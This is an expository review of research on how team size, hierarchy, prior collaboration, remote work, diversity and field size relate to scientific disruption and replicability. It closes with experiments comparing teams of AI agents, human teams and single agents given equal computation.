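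Evaluators also penalize interdisciplinary work. A disciplinary panel may apply standards that don't suit it, and a department may value only publications in its own field's journals. These penalties shrink or disappear at interdisciplinary journals and without disciplinary panels, so institutions can reduce them. The slow arrival of citations is harder to fix. A promotion committee that looks at three years of citations will undervalue papers that combine distant fields and do well over a thirteen-year period.

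Other difficulties come from the research problem itself. A method can fail in a new field because its assumptions don't hold there, and combining two theories may produce nothing useful. A researcher fluent in both fields could recognize some bad combinations early, but others would have to be tried first. Citations to interdisciplinary work vary widely, which is consistent with this, though uneven reviewing or differences in skill could also cause the variation.

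The citation studies can't separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues say that balanced papers may do worse because evenly combined disciplines are hard to integrate into something useful, or because readers trained in one discipline fail to recognize the papers' value. A better test would compare the interdisciplinary projects of researchers already trained in both fields with the same researchers' conventional projects, using reviewers who also know both fields. Any remaining difference in success would roughly indicate how much of the disadvantage comes from the problems themselves.

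## What matters about a team besides its size?

How a team is organized seems to affect what it produces, but it probably doesn't explain why disruption falls as teams grow. Large teams tend to be more hierarchical than small ones, and more of their members have worked together before or work in different cities. If one of these differences caused the low disruption scores, a large team could fix the problem by reorganizing. But in most studies that adjust for such differences, the disruption index (D) still falls with each additional author.

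### Flat and hierarchical teams

Some journals print a statement of what each author did. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected 89,575 of these statements from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*. They counted an author as a leader if the statement listed work such as conceiving, designing, supervising or writing. A team's L-ratio is the share of its authors who are leaders. A six-author team with one leader has an L-ratio of 0.17 and is called "tall", while one with six leaders has an L-ratio of 1 and is called "flat".

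Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the L-ratio for 16.4 million others. Flatter teams' papers had higher D scores and were more likely to rank in the top 10% for novelty, judged by how rarely a paper's topics appear together. Tall teams' papers received more citations within ten years, while flat teams' papers had more influence after twenty. These patterns held when the same person moved between teams, with controls for team size, career age and grants. The article shows the patterns as curves, and the regression estimates are in a supplement.

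The estimated L-ratio is only a rough guide to who led. Its correlation with the reported L-ratio is 0.66, so it captures about 44% of the variation. Because the model's inputs include the authors' career records and team size, some teams that look flat may just be small or consist of people with similar experience. Controlling for team size reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

Researchers can interpret even the printed statements in different ways. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, applied the same definition of a leader to 150,817 papers from *PNAS* and the PLOS journals. Outside China, Japan and South Korea, half the papers had an L-ratio above 0.75 and only 20.6% had one below 0.5. That implies an average above 0.5, but Xu and colleagues report averages of 0.45 for *PNAS* and 0.43 for *PLOS ONE*. The trends also differ. Xu and colleagues estimate that the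 share of tall teams rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015, whereas Liu and colleagues find that between 2009 and 2016 teams became flatter in every country they studied. The samples don't match exactly, but differences this large suggest that the results depend a lot on how researchers convert the statements into roles.

A narrower definition of leadership reverses the result for disruption. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, studied 141,550 PLOS papers and counted as leaders only the authors who "conceived and designed the experiments". As the share of such authors rises from zero to 100%, a paper's D falls by 5.6 percentile points, after controls for team size, number of references, field and year. In a team of seven, raising the number of such authors from two to five would lower D by about 2.4 points. Citations rise with the share until it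 reaches about 70%, then fall.

Liu and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the two definitions. They may be right, because a team in which many people write and supervise differs from one in which many people choose the question. Evans's explanation of the 2019 result, that large groups settle on ideas everyone can accept, could apply to conception in particular. But the studies also differ in other ways. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the same person in different teams, and they dropped papers in which every author had done every task, which are the flattest teams. A fair test would apply both definitions to the same papers.

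Hierarchy doesn't explain the effect of team size in these data. When Zhao and colleagues controlled for the share of authors who conceived the research, the decline in D per additional author grew from 0.20 to 0.36 percentile points. Large teams have a smaller share of such authors, and a smaller share is associated with higher disruption, so omitting the share had hidden part of the decline.

### People who haven't worked together before

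The best evidence that organization could matter more than size comes from physics. In *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research*, Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2020) analysed 482,566 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1893 and 2010. They defined a team's freshness as the share of its members who had never published with anyone else on the team.

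Fresher teams had higher D scores among papers with two, four and eight authors. As the number of authors rose, D tended to fall among teams with no fresh members, as in the 2019 study by Wu, Wang and Evans, but tended to rise among completely fresh teams. About 54% of pairs are completely fresh, compared with 4.6% of groups of eight, because a group of eight is completely fresh only if none of its 28 pairs has published together before. Zeng and colleagues suggest that disruption could therefore decline with team size because few large teams are fresh.

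They also measured how varied a paper's audience was by checking how often consecutive papers citing it had no other reference in common. Fresh teams' papers had more varied audiences too. Both results held among authors with similar numbers of earlier papers and in additional data from chemistry and computer science. Fresh teams' papers received fewer citations within ten years, but this difference disappeared among teams with similar publication records.

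It isn't clear that freshness causes the disruption. Zeng and colleagues point out that someone may have an original idea first and then look for new people to work on it. Established teams also tend to cite their own earlier papers, and people who build on that work will cite both the old papers and the new one, which lowers D. The lower D may mean that the team is really developing its earlier work, but it could also just reflect the team's citation habits.

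The meaning of "fresh" is especially doubtful for large teams. Eight chemists who had published together for years in chemistry journals would count as completely fresh on their first paper in a physics journal. The rare large fresh teams may therefore include many newcomers to physics journals, whose papers could differ from the usual ones for reasons other than being new to each other.

*Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) gives some support to the idea that composition changes the effect of size. It reports that teams with higher structural diversity, which it links to the combination of distinct knowledge communities, have higher D scores, and that the advantage grows with team size. The slope of D against the logarithm of team size is:

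slope = −0.031 + 0.017 × structural diversity

Structural diversity is measured in standard deviations from the average. For teams one standard deviation above average, D still falls with team size, but about half as steeply as for teams of average diversity. The slope reaches zero at about 1.8 standard deviations above average, so if the relationship is linear, size would stop mattering only for unusually diverse teams.

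Patent records are less informative. *Revealing the Intricate Effect of Collaboration on Innovation* reports that a team of inventors usually produces its most successful patents among its first ten. Most teams probably never file more than ten patents together, which could explain this result even if teams don't become less inventive over time.

### Members in different cities

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared onsite teams, whose members all worked in one city, with teams spread over several cities, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The share of papers with a positive D fell from 28% for onsite teams to 22% for teams whose members were on average more than 600 km apart. For patents, it fell from 67% to 55%.

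The table shows how much less likely remote teams were to write a paper with a positive D. Most of this difference for papers disappears with controls.

| Controls | Remote penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| Team size | 3.8 |
| Team size and period | 2.6 |
| The same, plus field and individual author | 1.5 |
| The same, plus career age, mix of disciplines and strength of ties | 0.9 |

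In the last of these models, each additional author lowers the probability of a positive D by 1.5 percentage points, so adding one colleague from the same city has a larger estimated effect than spreading the existing team over several cities. The remote penalty was smaller after 2000 (0.8 points) than before (1.3 points), perhaps because communication improved. The study counts any D above zero as disruptive, so a tiny change in D can reclassify a paper.

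The evidence on what people do in remote teams is more interesting. For 21,373 scientists who worked in both kinds of team, contribution statements show how often they took part in each task:

| Task | Onsite | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Lin and colleagues also followed 15,294 pairs of scientists who had worked together both onsite and remotely. The two conceived the research together in 33.5% of their onsite papers and 28.3% of their remote ones. This drop is fairly convincing because the people are the same and the measure doesn't depend on D.

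This test still doesn't isolate the effect of distance. A student who takes a job elsewhere usually starts their own projects, and may then contribute only data to a former supervisor's paper. The pair would conceive less research together even if distance made no difference.

Less prominent members also help conceive the research less often in remote teams than in onsite ones. In onsite teams, two coauthors conceived the research together about 34% of the time, regardless of how much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, they did so 33% of the time when their counts were similar and 23% of the time when their counts differed by a factor of 10,000. Lin and colleagues argue that remote work gives newcomers fewer chances to learn how to develop an idea.

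In the study, remote teams, which did less joint conception, also introduced new ideas less often. Among papers, 0.40% of onsite ones and 0.32% of remote ones introduced a new scientific concept. Among patents, 3.33% of onsite ones and 3.22% of remote ones introduced a new technology code. These appear to be raw averages. Remote teams have become more common over time, so some of the difference probably comes from publication date, as in the comparison of new concepts by team size.

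### Variety among members

Members of a team can differ in gender, in expertise or in how broadly each has worked. The evidence on gender is mixed. In 2022, Yang and colleagues reported that gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas, but *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review that cites this result, calls the evidence on gender diversity and team performance equivocal. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* likewise reports that some studies of group creativity found benefits, some found harm and others found no effect.

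*Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* (Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues, 2013) found that mixed-gender author teams at one ecology centre received 34% more citations than single-gender teams. Team size can confound such comparisons because larger teams are more likely to be mixed and also receive more citations. If 30% of researchers are women and teams form at random, 42% of pairs will be mixed, compared with 92% of teams of seven. Mixed teams would therefore receive more citations on average even if gender had no effect.

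After controlling for team size and other characteristics, Zhao and colleagues found that mixed-gender teams received only about 4% more citations, and they found no difference in D. They inferred gender from names, correctly for 88% of the authors they could check. Such errors tend to make a real difference look smaller.

The evidence for differences in expertise is somewhat better. *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration* cites earlier research in which task-related diversity, such as differences in expertise and education, improved team outcomes, while demographic diversity did not. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* finds that biomedical papers are more likely to become hits when the team has an unusual combination of backgrounds. The probability of a hit rises faster still with the distance between the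 team's earlier publications and the journal that publishes the new paper.

That last result seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, the finding by Hill and colleagues that researchers have less impact when they move away from their earlier work. One possible reason is that outsiders' papers have to impress reviewers in an unfamiliar field, so those that get published there may be unusually good. The two studies also measure different things, since a chemist who publishes a chemical method in a medical journal reaches a distant audience without leaving chemistry.

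Pelletier and Wirtz (2023), in *Sails and Anchors*, looked at how broadly each member of a biomedical team had published. They call researchers "exploratory" if their past work covers many subjects and "exploitative" if it concentrates on a few. Teams made up largely of exploitative researchers tended to consolidate existing work. Teams with a substantial share of both types were the most disruptive and combined the most distant knowledge. Having more exploratory members increased novelty only up to a point.

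Pelletier and Wirtz suggest that exploratory researchers propose unusual ideas, which specialists then question and fit into existing knowledge. This is plausible, but publication records don't show who proposed what. Seniority could also produce the pattern, because a professor with 200 papers has had time to cover many subjects, while a student with three will usually look like a specialist. Unless the measure fully adjusts for the number of papers each person has published, the best mix may partly reflect the usual makeup of a laboratory, with a senior researcher and several students.

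### Does "synergy" explain the effect of size?

The most ambitious claim about composition is in *Synergy, not size* (Zheng and Hou, 2025), a preprint that analyzes 14.3 million papers in 19 disciplines. It reports that collaborative synergy accounts for 75 to 85% of the relationship between team composition and disruption. Zheng and Hou calculate synergy from team size, so their analysis doesn't support the conclusion of *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), a blog post about the preprint, that size was never the cause and was only a proxy for how a team combines skills and viewpoints.

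They assume that the most common team sizes in a field are the ones that work best. If L(g) is the number of papers with g authors, they first calculate p(g), the share of all authorships that belong to teams of that size:

p(g) = g × L(g) / the sum of x × L(x) over all team sizes x

The synergy factor is then:

R(g) = g × p(g) / the sum of p(x)² over all team sizes x

Suppose a field has 100 papers:

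| Authors (g) | Papers | Share of authorships, p(g) | Synergy factor, R(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.40 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.67 |

Pairs have the highest synergy here, although the calculation contains no information about anyone's skills. Zheng and Hou fit a smooth curve to these values and give each paper the value for its field and team size. Every chemistry paper with five authors therefore gets a score of about 6.4, regardless of how well its authors complement one another or get along.

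A mediation analysis tests whether one variable affects another through a third. Zheng and Hou's third variable, synergy, is just a curved function of team size. Their analysis can therefore show that disruption doesn't change in a straight line as teams grow, but it can't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of size. They acknowledge that they inferred synergy from collaboration patterns instead of measuring it directly, but this understates the problem.

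Publication data include some information about team members, such as their variety in age, productivity and discipline, but this information doesn't provide a simple rule for choosing a team. Variety in age, for example, strengthened the link between the synergy factor and D in biology and psychology but weakened it in political science and sociology.

In the preprint, papers with a "key author" have a D 561% higher than other papers. A key author is someone in the top 10% of their discipline for citations, number of papers or the average D of their past work. The difference in D is only 0.0149, but the percentage is large because the average for other papers is close to zero, at roughly 0.003.

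The results for the different kinds of key author don't fit the total well either. Authors with a disruptive record raise D by 0.0152, highly cited authors lower it by 0.0150 and prolific authors raise it by 0.0009. The three kinds are about equally common, so averaging their effects gives less than 0.001 per paper with a key author, compared with the total of 0.0149. Effects from matched comparisons don't have to add up exactly, but this gap is large enough that the total needs checking.

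It is also unsurprising that people with high past D scores get high scores again. They may keep having original ideas, or they may keep writing papers with short reference lists.

### How strong is the causal evidence?

The studies use quite different comparisons, and some of their findings would hold even if D turned out to be a poor measure of disruption.

| Feature of the team | Strongest comparison | Evidence that doesn't use D |
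|---|---|---|
| Flat or tall | Same person in different teams | Novelty of topics, long-term citations |
| Share who conceive the research | Matched papers by different teams | Citations only |
| Prior collaboration | Different teams of the same size | Variety of the citing papers |
| Distance | Same person and same pair, onsite and remote | Joint conception, new concepts |
| Exploratory and specialised members | Different teams | Novelty |
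| Key authors | Matched papers by different teams | None for the 561% claim |

Comparing the same person in different teams doesn't remove differences between projects, and neither did the 2019 comparison of team sizes. A researcher may choose equal partners for a speculative project and direct a group of assistants for a routine one. Xu and colleagues accept that the causes of the patterns they found remain unclear.

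Matching has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues paired papers with similar team size, field, year, number of references and experience among the people who conceived the work. But pairing papers this way can't account for the ambition of each project, which might affect both how many people helped plan the research and how disruptive it was.

None of these studies uses a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the research changes how a team works. For example, if building repairs separated two laboratories for a year, researchers could compare the laboratories' joint work before, during and after. Teams of AI agents allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can assign the same task to differently organized teams.

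The dispute over D affects some of these results more than others. Huang and Xie argue that longer reference lists lower D, which Lin and colleagues deny in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. If Huang and Xie are right, any feature of a team that goes with longer lists could appear to reduce disruption. Zhao and colleagues controlled for the number of references, but the remote-collaboration study did not. That study also found that the same pairs of researchers conceive less research together when they are apart. This finding doesn't depend on citations, so it is more secure than the study's finding about disruption.

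## What happens when a whole field grows or converges?

As a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already highly cited, and new papers are less likely to become highly cited themselves. Findings are also less likely to hold up when the same people keep confirming them with the same methods. A collective of AI copies could have both problems even if its developer divided it into small teams, because the teams would still work on the same questions and read each other's results.

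Small teams could make crowding worse. If each team writes one paper, a thousand researchers produce 100 papers in teams of ten but 500 in pairs.

### Large fields and their most-cited papers

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans examined 90.6 million Web of Science papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. (Evans was also the senior author of the 2019 study of team size.) They treated each of the database's 241 subjects as a field and measured its size by the number of papers published in it each year. The table shows how citations within electrical and electronic engineering shifted as the field grew.

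| Papers a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just above 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just above 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of the 50 most-cited papers in each field from one year to the next. The correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000 (1 would mean an identical order). In the largest fields, the most-cited papers on average received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

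New papers were less likely to reach the top 0.1% by citations if many others came out in the same year. For papers from 1980 that did reach it, the fitted median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers and less than one year in a field with 100,000. The few papers that become famous in a large field therefore tend to do so almost immediately, instead of gradually gaining readers through other papers' reference lists.

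Chu and Evans attribute these patterns to limited attention. Reviewers and readers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to work they already know, which encourages authors to tie their ideas to famous papers. New ideas also compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to the sandpile used to illustrate self-organized criticality. If sand falls slowly, one grain can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if it falls quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far.

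The study's *Supplementary Information* offers some support for this explanation. When electrical engineering published ten times as many papers, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. So the change doesn't come only from newcomers who learned the field from a fixed reading list. But the data cover only what people cited, not what they read or ignored.

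Some of the concentration probably comes from low citation counts per paper in smaller fields. At 10,000 papers a year, the bottom half of papers received 43.7% of the citations, close to an equal share. That is possible only if nearly all the papers counted had the same number of citations that year, presumably one. As papers receive more citations each, the citations can be distributed more unequally. Rankings also become steadier, because one extra citation affects the rank of a paper with 400 much less than that of a paper with four.

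Fields also tend to age as they grow. With controls for subject and year, a tenfold increase in size raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without those controls, the figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so the controls remove nearly two-thirds of the relationship.

A field may still be progressing even if its list of famous papers stays the same. The most-cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure small quantities of protein. It has been the most cited every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant in that time. Researchers may keep citing a standard method while their ideas about everything else change. Progress may also happen in specialties smaller than the study's 241 subjects, and the study couldn't examine those specialties.

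Disruption scores (D) also fell with field size. The fitted share of papers with a positive D was 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. Over the same range, the share in the most disruptive 5% of all papers fell from 8.8% to 0.6%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from citation shares because D has the technical faults already described. In a large field, more papers cite a paper's references without citing the paper itself, which pushes its score towards zero regardless of what the paper contributed. These citations can't turn a positive score negative by themselves, although longer reference lists can.

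Park, Leahey and Funk used the same measure in *Nature* in 2023 to argue that science as a whole has become less disruptive. The size of that decline is still in dispute. In a comment in *Nature* in August 2026, Vincent Holst and colleagues blamed part of it on records with missing reference lists, and their university, VUB in Brussels, claims that almost all of it disappears once these records are corrected. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a large decline remains even with their critics' data, metric and statistical model. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the remaining decline equals the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate.

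### Overlapping authors and replication

Even a field that publishes few papers can lack variety if the same people write most of them. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested whether this affects how reliable findings are. They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene. They checked these claims against data from a large programme in which robots had exposed cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how the genes responded.

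A claim counted as replicated if the robots' experiments found an effect in the same direction. By this measure, 55.6% of claims replicated, compared with about half if claims were matched to results at random. Among effects that were consistent across cell types, doses and durations, 60.4% replicated. These rates are low, but the robots' data also contain errors, which may explain some of the failures.

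Danchev and colleagues studied the groups behind 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in the experiments. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims whose papers had the least overlap in authors as for those with the most. The ratio was also about six for overlap in methods and 5.5 for overlap in references.

A claim was more centralised if the papers on it were divided more unequally among their authors. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralised. For example, if the least centralised claims replicated 70% of the time, the most centralised would replicate 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. All these ratios compare opposite ends of a scale, so the difference between two ordinary claims would be much smaller.

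If a centralised community had done all the work on a widely supported claim, that claim had about the same predicted chance of replicating as one reported in a single paper. Papers that shared authors agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate groups. Some of the extra agreement presumably comes from shared errors or from researchers' reluctance to publish results that contradict their own earlier papers.

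The centralisation score is zero when the same five people write both papers on a claim, because the work is divided equally among them, but it is also zero when two separate teams write one paper each. The overlap scores do distinguish these cases, and they give a result in the same direction as centralisation. However, when all the measures were included in one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others.

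It's also unclear whether independence makes research more reliable. A group that tries to confirm a false claim and fails may never publish the attempt, so claims with several independent supporters will tend to be the true ones. Readers can treat independent support as a good sign either way, but for someone organizing research, dividing a laboratory into separate groups might not make any of them more accurate.

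### When a star scientist dies

The deaths of prominent scientists provide a natural experiment, which the studies of team composition lacked. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while active in research. They used an algorithm that compares the content of papers to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had recently worked, and compared these with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

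After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the newcomers had made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of them had published little or nothing in the subfield before, but they weren't necessarily young.

The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't clearly change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but brought in ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield accounted for the growth. Azoulay and colleagues calculated disruption scores and found no sign that the newcomers' papers had radically displaced earlier work.

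The experiment shows how losing a star affects who publishes in a subfield and how well their papers do. A star's death is unlikely to come just when a subfield is about to attract outsiders for other reasons, especially if the death is sudden, as 41% of these were. The affected subfields also showed no unusual growth beforehand. The causal evidence is therefore much stronger than in the studies of field size and replication.

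The study doesn't identify why outsiders had stayed away. Few of the stars could have blocked them directly. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that review US National Institutes of Health grants, and only three edited journals. Outside papers increased by about 13% after the death of a more highly cited star, compared with 4% after the death of a less cited one, so outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Entry also appeared weaker where the remaining researchers formed a close group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

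The experiment also doesn't show how much science as a whole gained, because the outsiders came from other fields and the study doesn't subtract the work they would otherwise have done there. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields organized very differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

The result is about eminence more than old age, since the median star died at 61. In a 2026 *Science* article, Cui and colleagues separately claimed that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as their careers go on, and that the absence of mandatory retirement contributes to a decline in disruption. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject that article's use of D. Azoulay's main results don't depend on D, but they don't support mandatory retirement either.

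### Scientists who use AI tools

A shared tool might also make a field converge. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

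To find papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT on titles and abstracts. They started with papers from well-known AI journals and conferences, then used the model to help identify more such venues for a second round of training. The final model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Experts labelled 1,320 papers to check the model, which achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.875. A random sample of that size would contain only about ten AI papers, too few for a good test. A sample with extra AI papers would be more informative but could overstate the model's precision on the full collection, where even a small error rate among the other 41 million papers would add many false positives.

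Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Some of this advantage probably comes from how they classified people. They counted scientists as AI users if they had published a paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have a 3% chance of counting as a user, and one with 100 papers would have a 63% chance. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but such scientists can still differ greatly in later output.

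To measure the range of topics, they used another language model to place each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same discipline, and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. After 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers were also more concentrated on particular topics, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

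This result compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science covers fewer topics than it would without AI, even though the abstract describes it as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics studied. AI papers also made up less than 1% of the total. The positions came from titles and abstracts, so shared vocabulary, such as "neural network", could bring AI papers closer together even if their subjects were equally varied. Comparing them with papers that share another method, such as mass spectrometry, would show whether AI has an unusual effect.

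The 22% fall in engagement is also narrower than it sounds. For each paper, Hao and colleagues took all the later papers that cited it and counted how often these cited each other:

engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Engagement is the share of possible citations among papers citing the same work that were actually made. If ten papers cite the same work, 45 citations among them are possible, so 9 actual citations would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing AI research than among papers citing other research. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many researchers work on the same popular topics without responding to each other.

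Papers that cite the same AI paper may cite each other less often for less worrying reasons. They covered a slightly wider range of topics (3.46%) than papers citing non-AI work, and a geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other. AI papers also received almost twice as many citations a year. The number of possible links between citing papers grows roughly with the square of the number of those papers, but each paper can list only so many references, so popular papers will tend to score lower unless the comparison adjusts for citations.

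Teams on AI papers were smaller, averaging 5.57 authors rather than 6.90, mainly because they included fewer junior researchers. So in these data, smaller teams went together with a narrower range of topics. Evans coauthored this study and the studies of field size and replication, so they are not independent sources by the standard of Danchev and colleagues.

We can infer little from these findings about AI systems that conduct research themselves. The most common methods in the flagged papers included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are older ways to sort and simplify data, and the neural networks used for images. People chose the questions and used these tools to answer them. The data include only about two years of generative AI, and a scientist who used a chatbot to write code but didn't mention AI in the title or abstract would count as a non-user.

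Hao and colleagues found that data availability was the main factor associated with where scientists used AI. That makes sense for older machine-learning tools, which usually need a large dataset to be useful. An AI agent that can design experiments and collect its own data would depend less on existing data, though it might still favour data-rich problems because their answers are easier to check.

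## What have experiments with teams of AI agents found?

Adding agents to a team has brought small gains at best, and much of the apparent advantage of teams disappears when a single agent gets the same computation. What the agents read and when they share their ideas seem to matter more than how many agents there are. Sharing ideas can make the agents' ideas more alike, but it has also helped agents set records on mathematical problems.

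None of these experiments uses the disruption index, because it needs years of later citations and research by AI agents is too recent. Researchers use three substitutes: judges' ratings of how novel an idea is, the spread of a set of ideas, and progress on problems that a computer can check. Ratings and spread can differ, since a model that gave the same highly novel idea a thousand times would produce a set with high ratings and no spread.

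### From three agents to six

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave human and AI teams six problems, such as reducing plastic waste or coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Each team submitted one idea per problem. Five trained judges, who didn't know which ideas came from people, rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

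| Team | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 AI agents | 0.479 | 0.606 | 0.280 |
| 6 AI agents | 0.511 | 0.558 | 0.271 |
| 3 people | 0.320 | 0.553 | 0.155 |
| 6 people | 0.287 | 0.600 | 0.142 |

The larger AI teams had more novel but less useful ideas, so their creativity barely changed. In larger human teams, ideas were less novel but more useful. The standard errors only weakly support the conclusion that size affects people and AI agents in opposite ways, because the changes for AI teams are probably real but those for human teams could be chance. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower creativity of larger teams to the effort of coordination, although neither fall in creativity was statistically significant.

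All the AI agents in this comparison were copies of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Hu and colleagues also tested o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, but only in teams of three. The way the discussion was organized made less difference with o3. The gap in creativity between the best and worst ways was 0.096 for GPT-4.1, 0.038 for o3 with little reasoning and 0.023 for o3 with a lot. Results from GPT-4.1 may therefore overstate how much discussion helps newer models.

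For each model, the best team also beat a single agent, by 0.298 to 0.253 for GPT-4.1 and by 0.345 to 0.306 for o3 with a lot of reasoning. This comparison favors the teams, because the top score among several arrangements usually overstates how good that arrangement is. Having several copies was not enough by itself. GPT-4.1 teams that wrote and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, below the single agent.

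### Simulated scientists

The best-known earlier tests of team size and membership used VirSci, a system introduced in *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (2024). Its agents play the roles of real scientists, form teams and discuss ideas for papers. On average, its ideas scored 13.8% higher than a single agent's on alignment with current research and 44.1% higher on potential impact. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), VirSci worked best with eight members, five rounds of discussion and 50% diversity. The survey reports a novelty score of 5.24 for VirSci, 6% higher than the 4.94 for a single-agent system.

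VirSci's fresh teams also tended to have more innovative ideas, which matches what Zeng and colleagues found among physicists. But agents have no shared past, so "fresh" must mean something different here. *Dynamic Knowledge Exchange and Dual-diversity Review* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that chooses teams the way VirSci does. A table records how many papers each pair of scientists has written together, and the system adds one to every entry so that strangers are more likely to be teamed up.

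The agents in a fresh team play scientists who haven't published together. Those scientists probably have less similar backgrounds than past coauthors do, so the model receives more varied material. That variety could explain the result even if meeting new colleagues has no benefit.

Eight agents that each speak in five rounds make 40 contributions, but a single agent that produced as much text might do just as well.

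### Teams with the same amount of computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out what a fair opponent for a team would be. Computation is usually counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and, from the second round on, each agent reads the others' latest answers. The debate then uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

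N = K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

Here r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, N = 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. Such a debate should therefore have to beat a vote among 20 separate answers, but many studies compare debate with a single answer.

Choi and colleagues' earlier results, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, show how much this matters. The results are averages over 14 combinations of model and test.

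| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Five agents debating for two rounds | 71.5% |
| Majority vote among five separate answers | 74.7% |

Counting the debaters' five opening answers as votes gave a better result than having them debate. The debate looks like an improvement only when the vote is left out of the comparison.

Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage vanished when the one model could answer several times. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, debate scored 1.5 percentage points below separate answers that used the same number of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that single agents matched or beat teams on questions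 that require several linked steps when both had equal budgets for thinking.

One reason is that agents with the same prompt have no new evidence to give each other. Discussion may help them use the evidence they have, but thinking for longer alone may help too. Discussion can do more when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose three agents each see a different coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two of them can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty.

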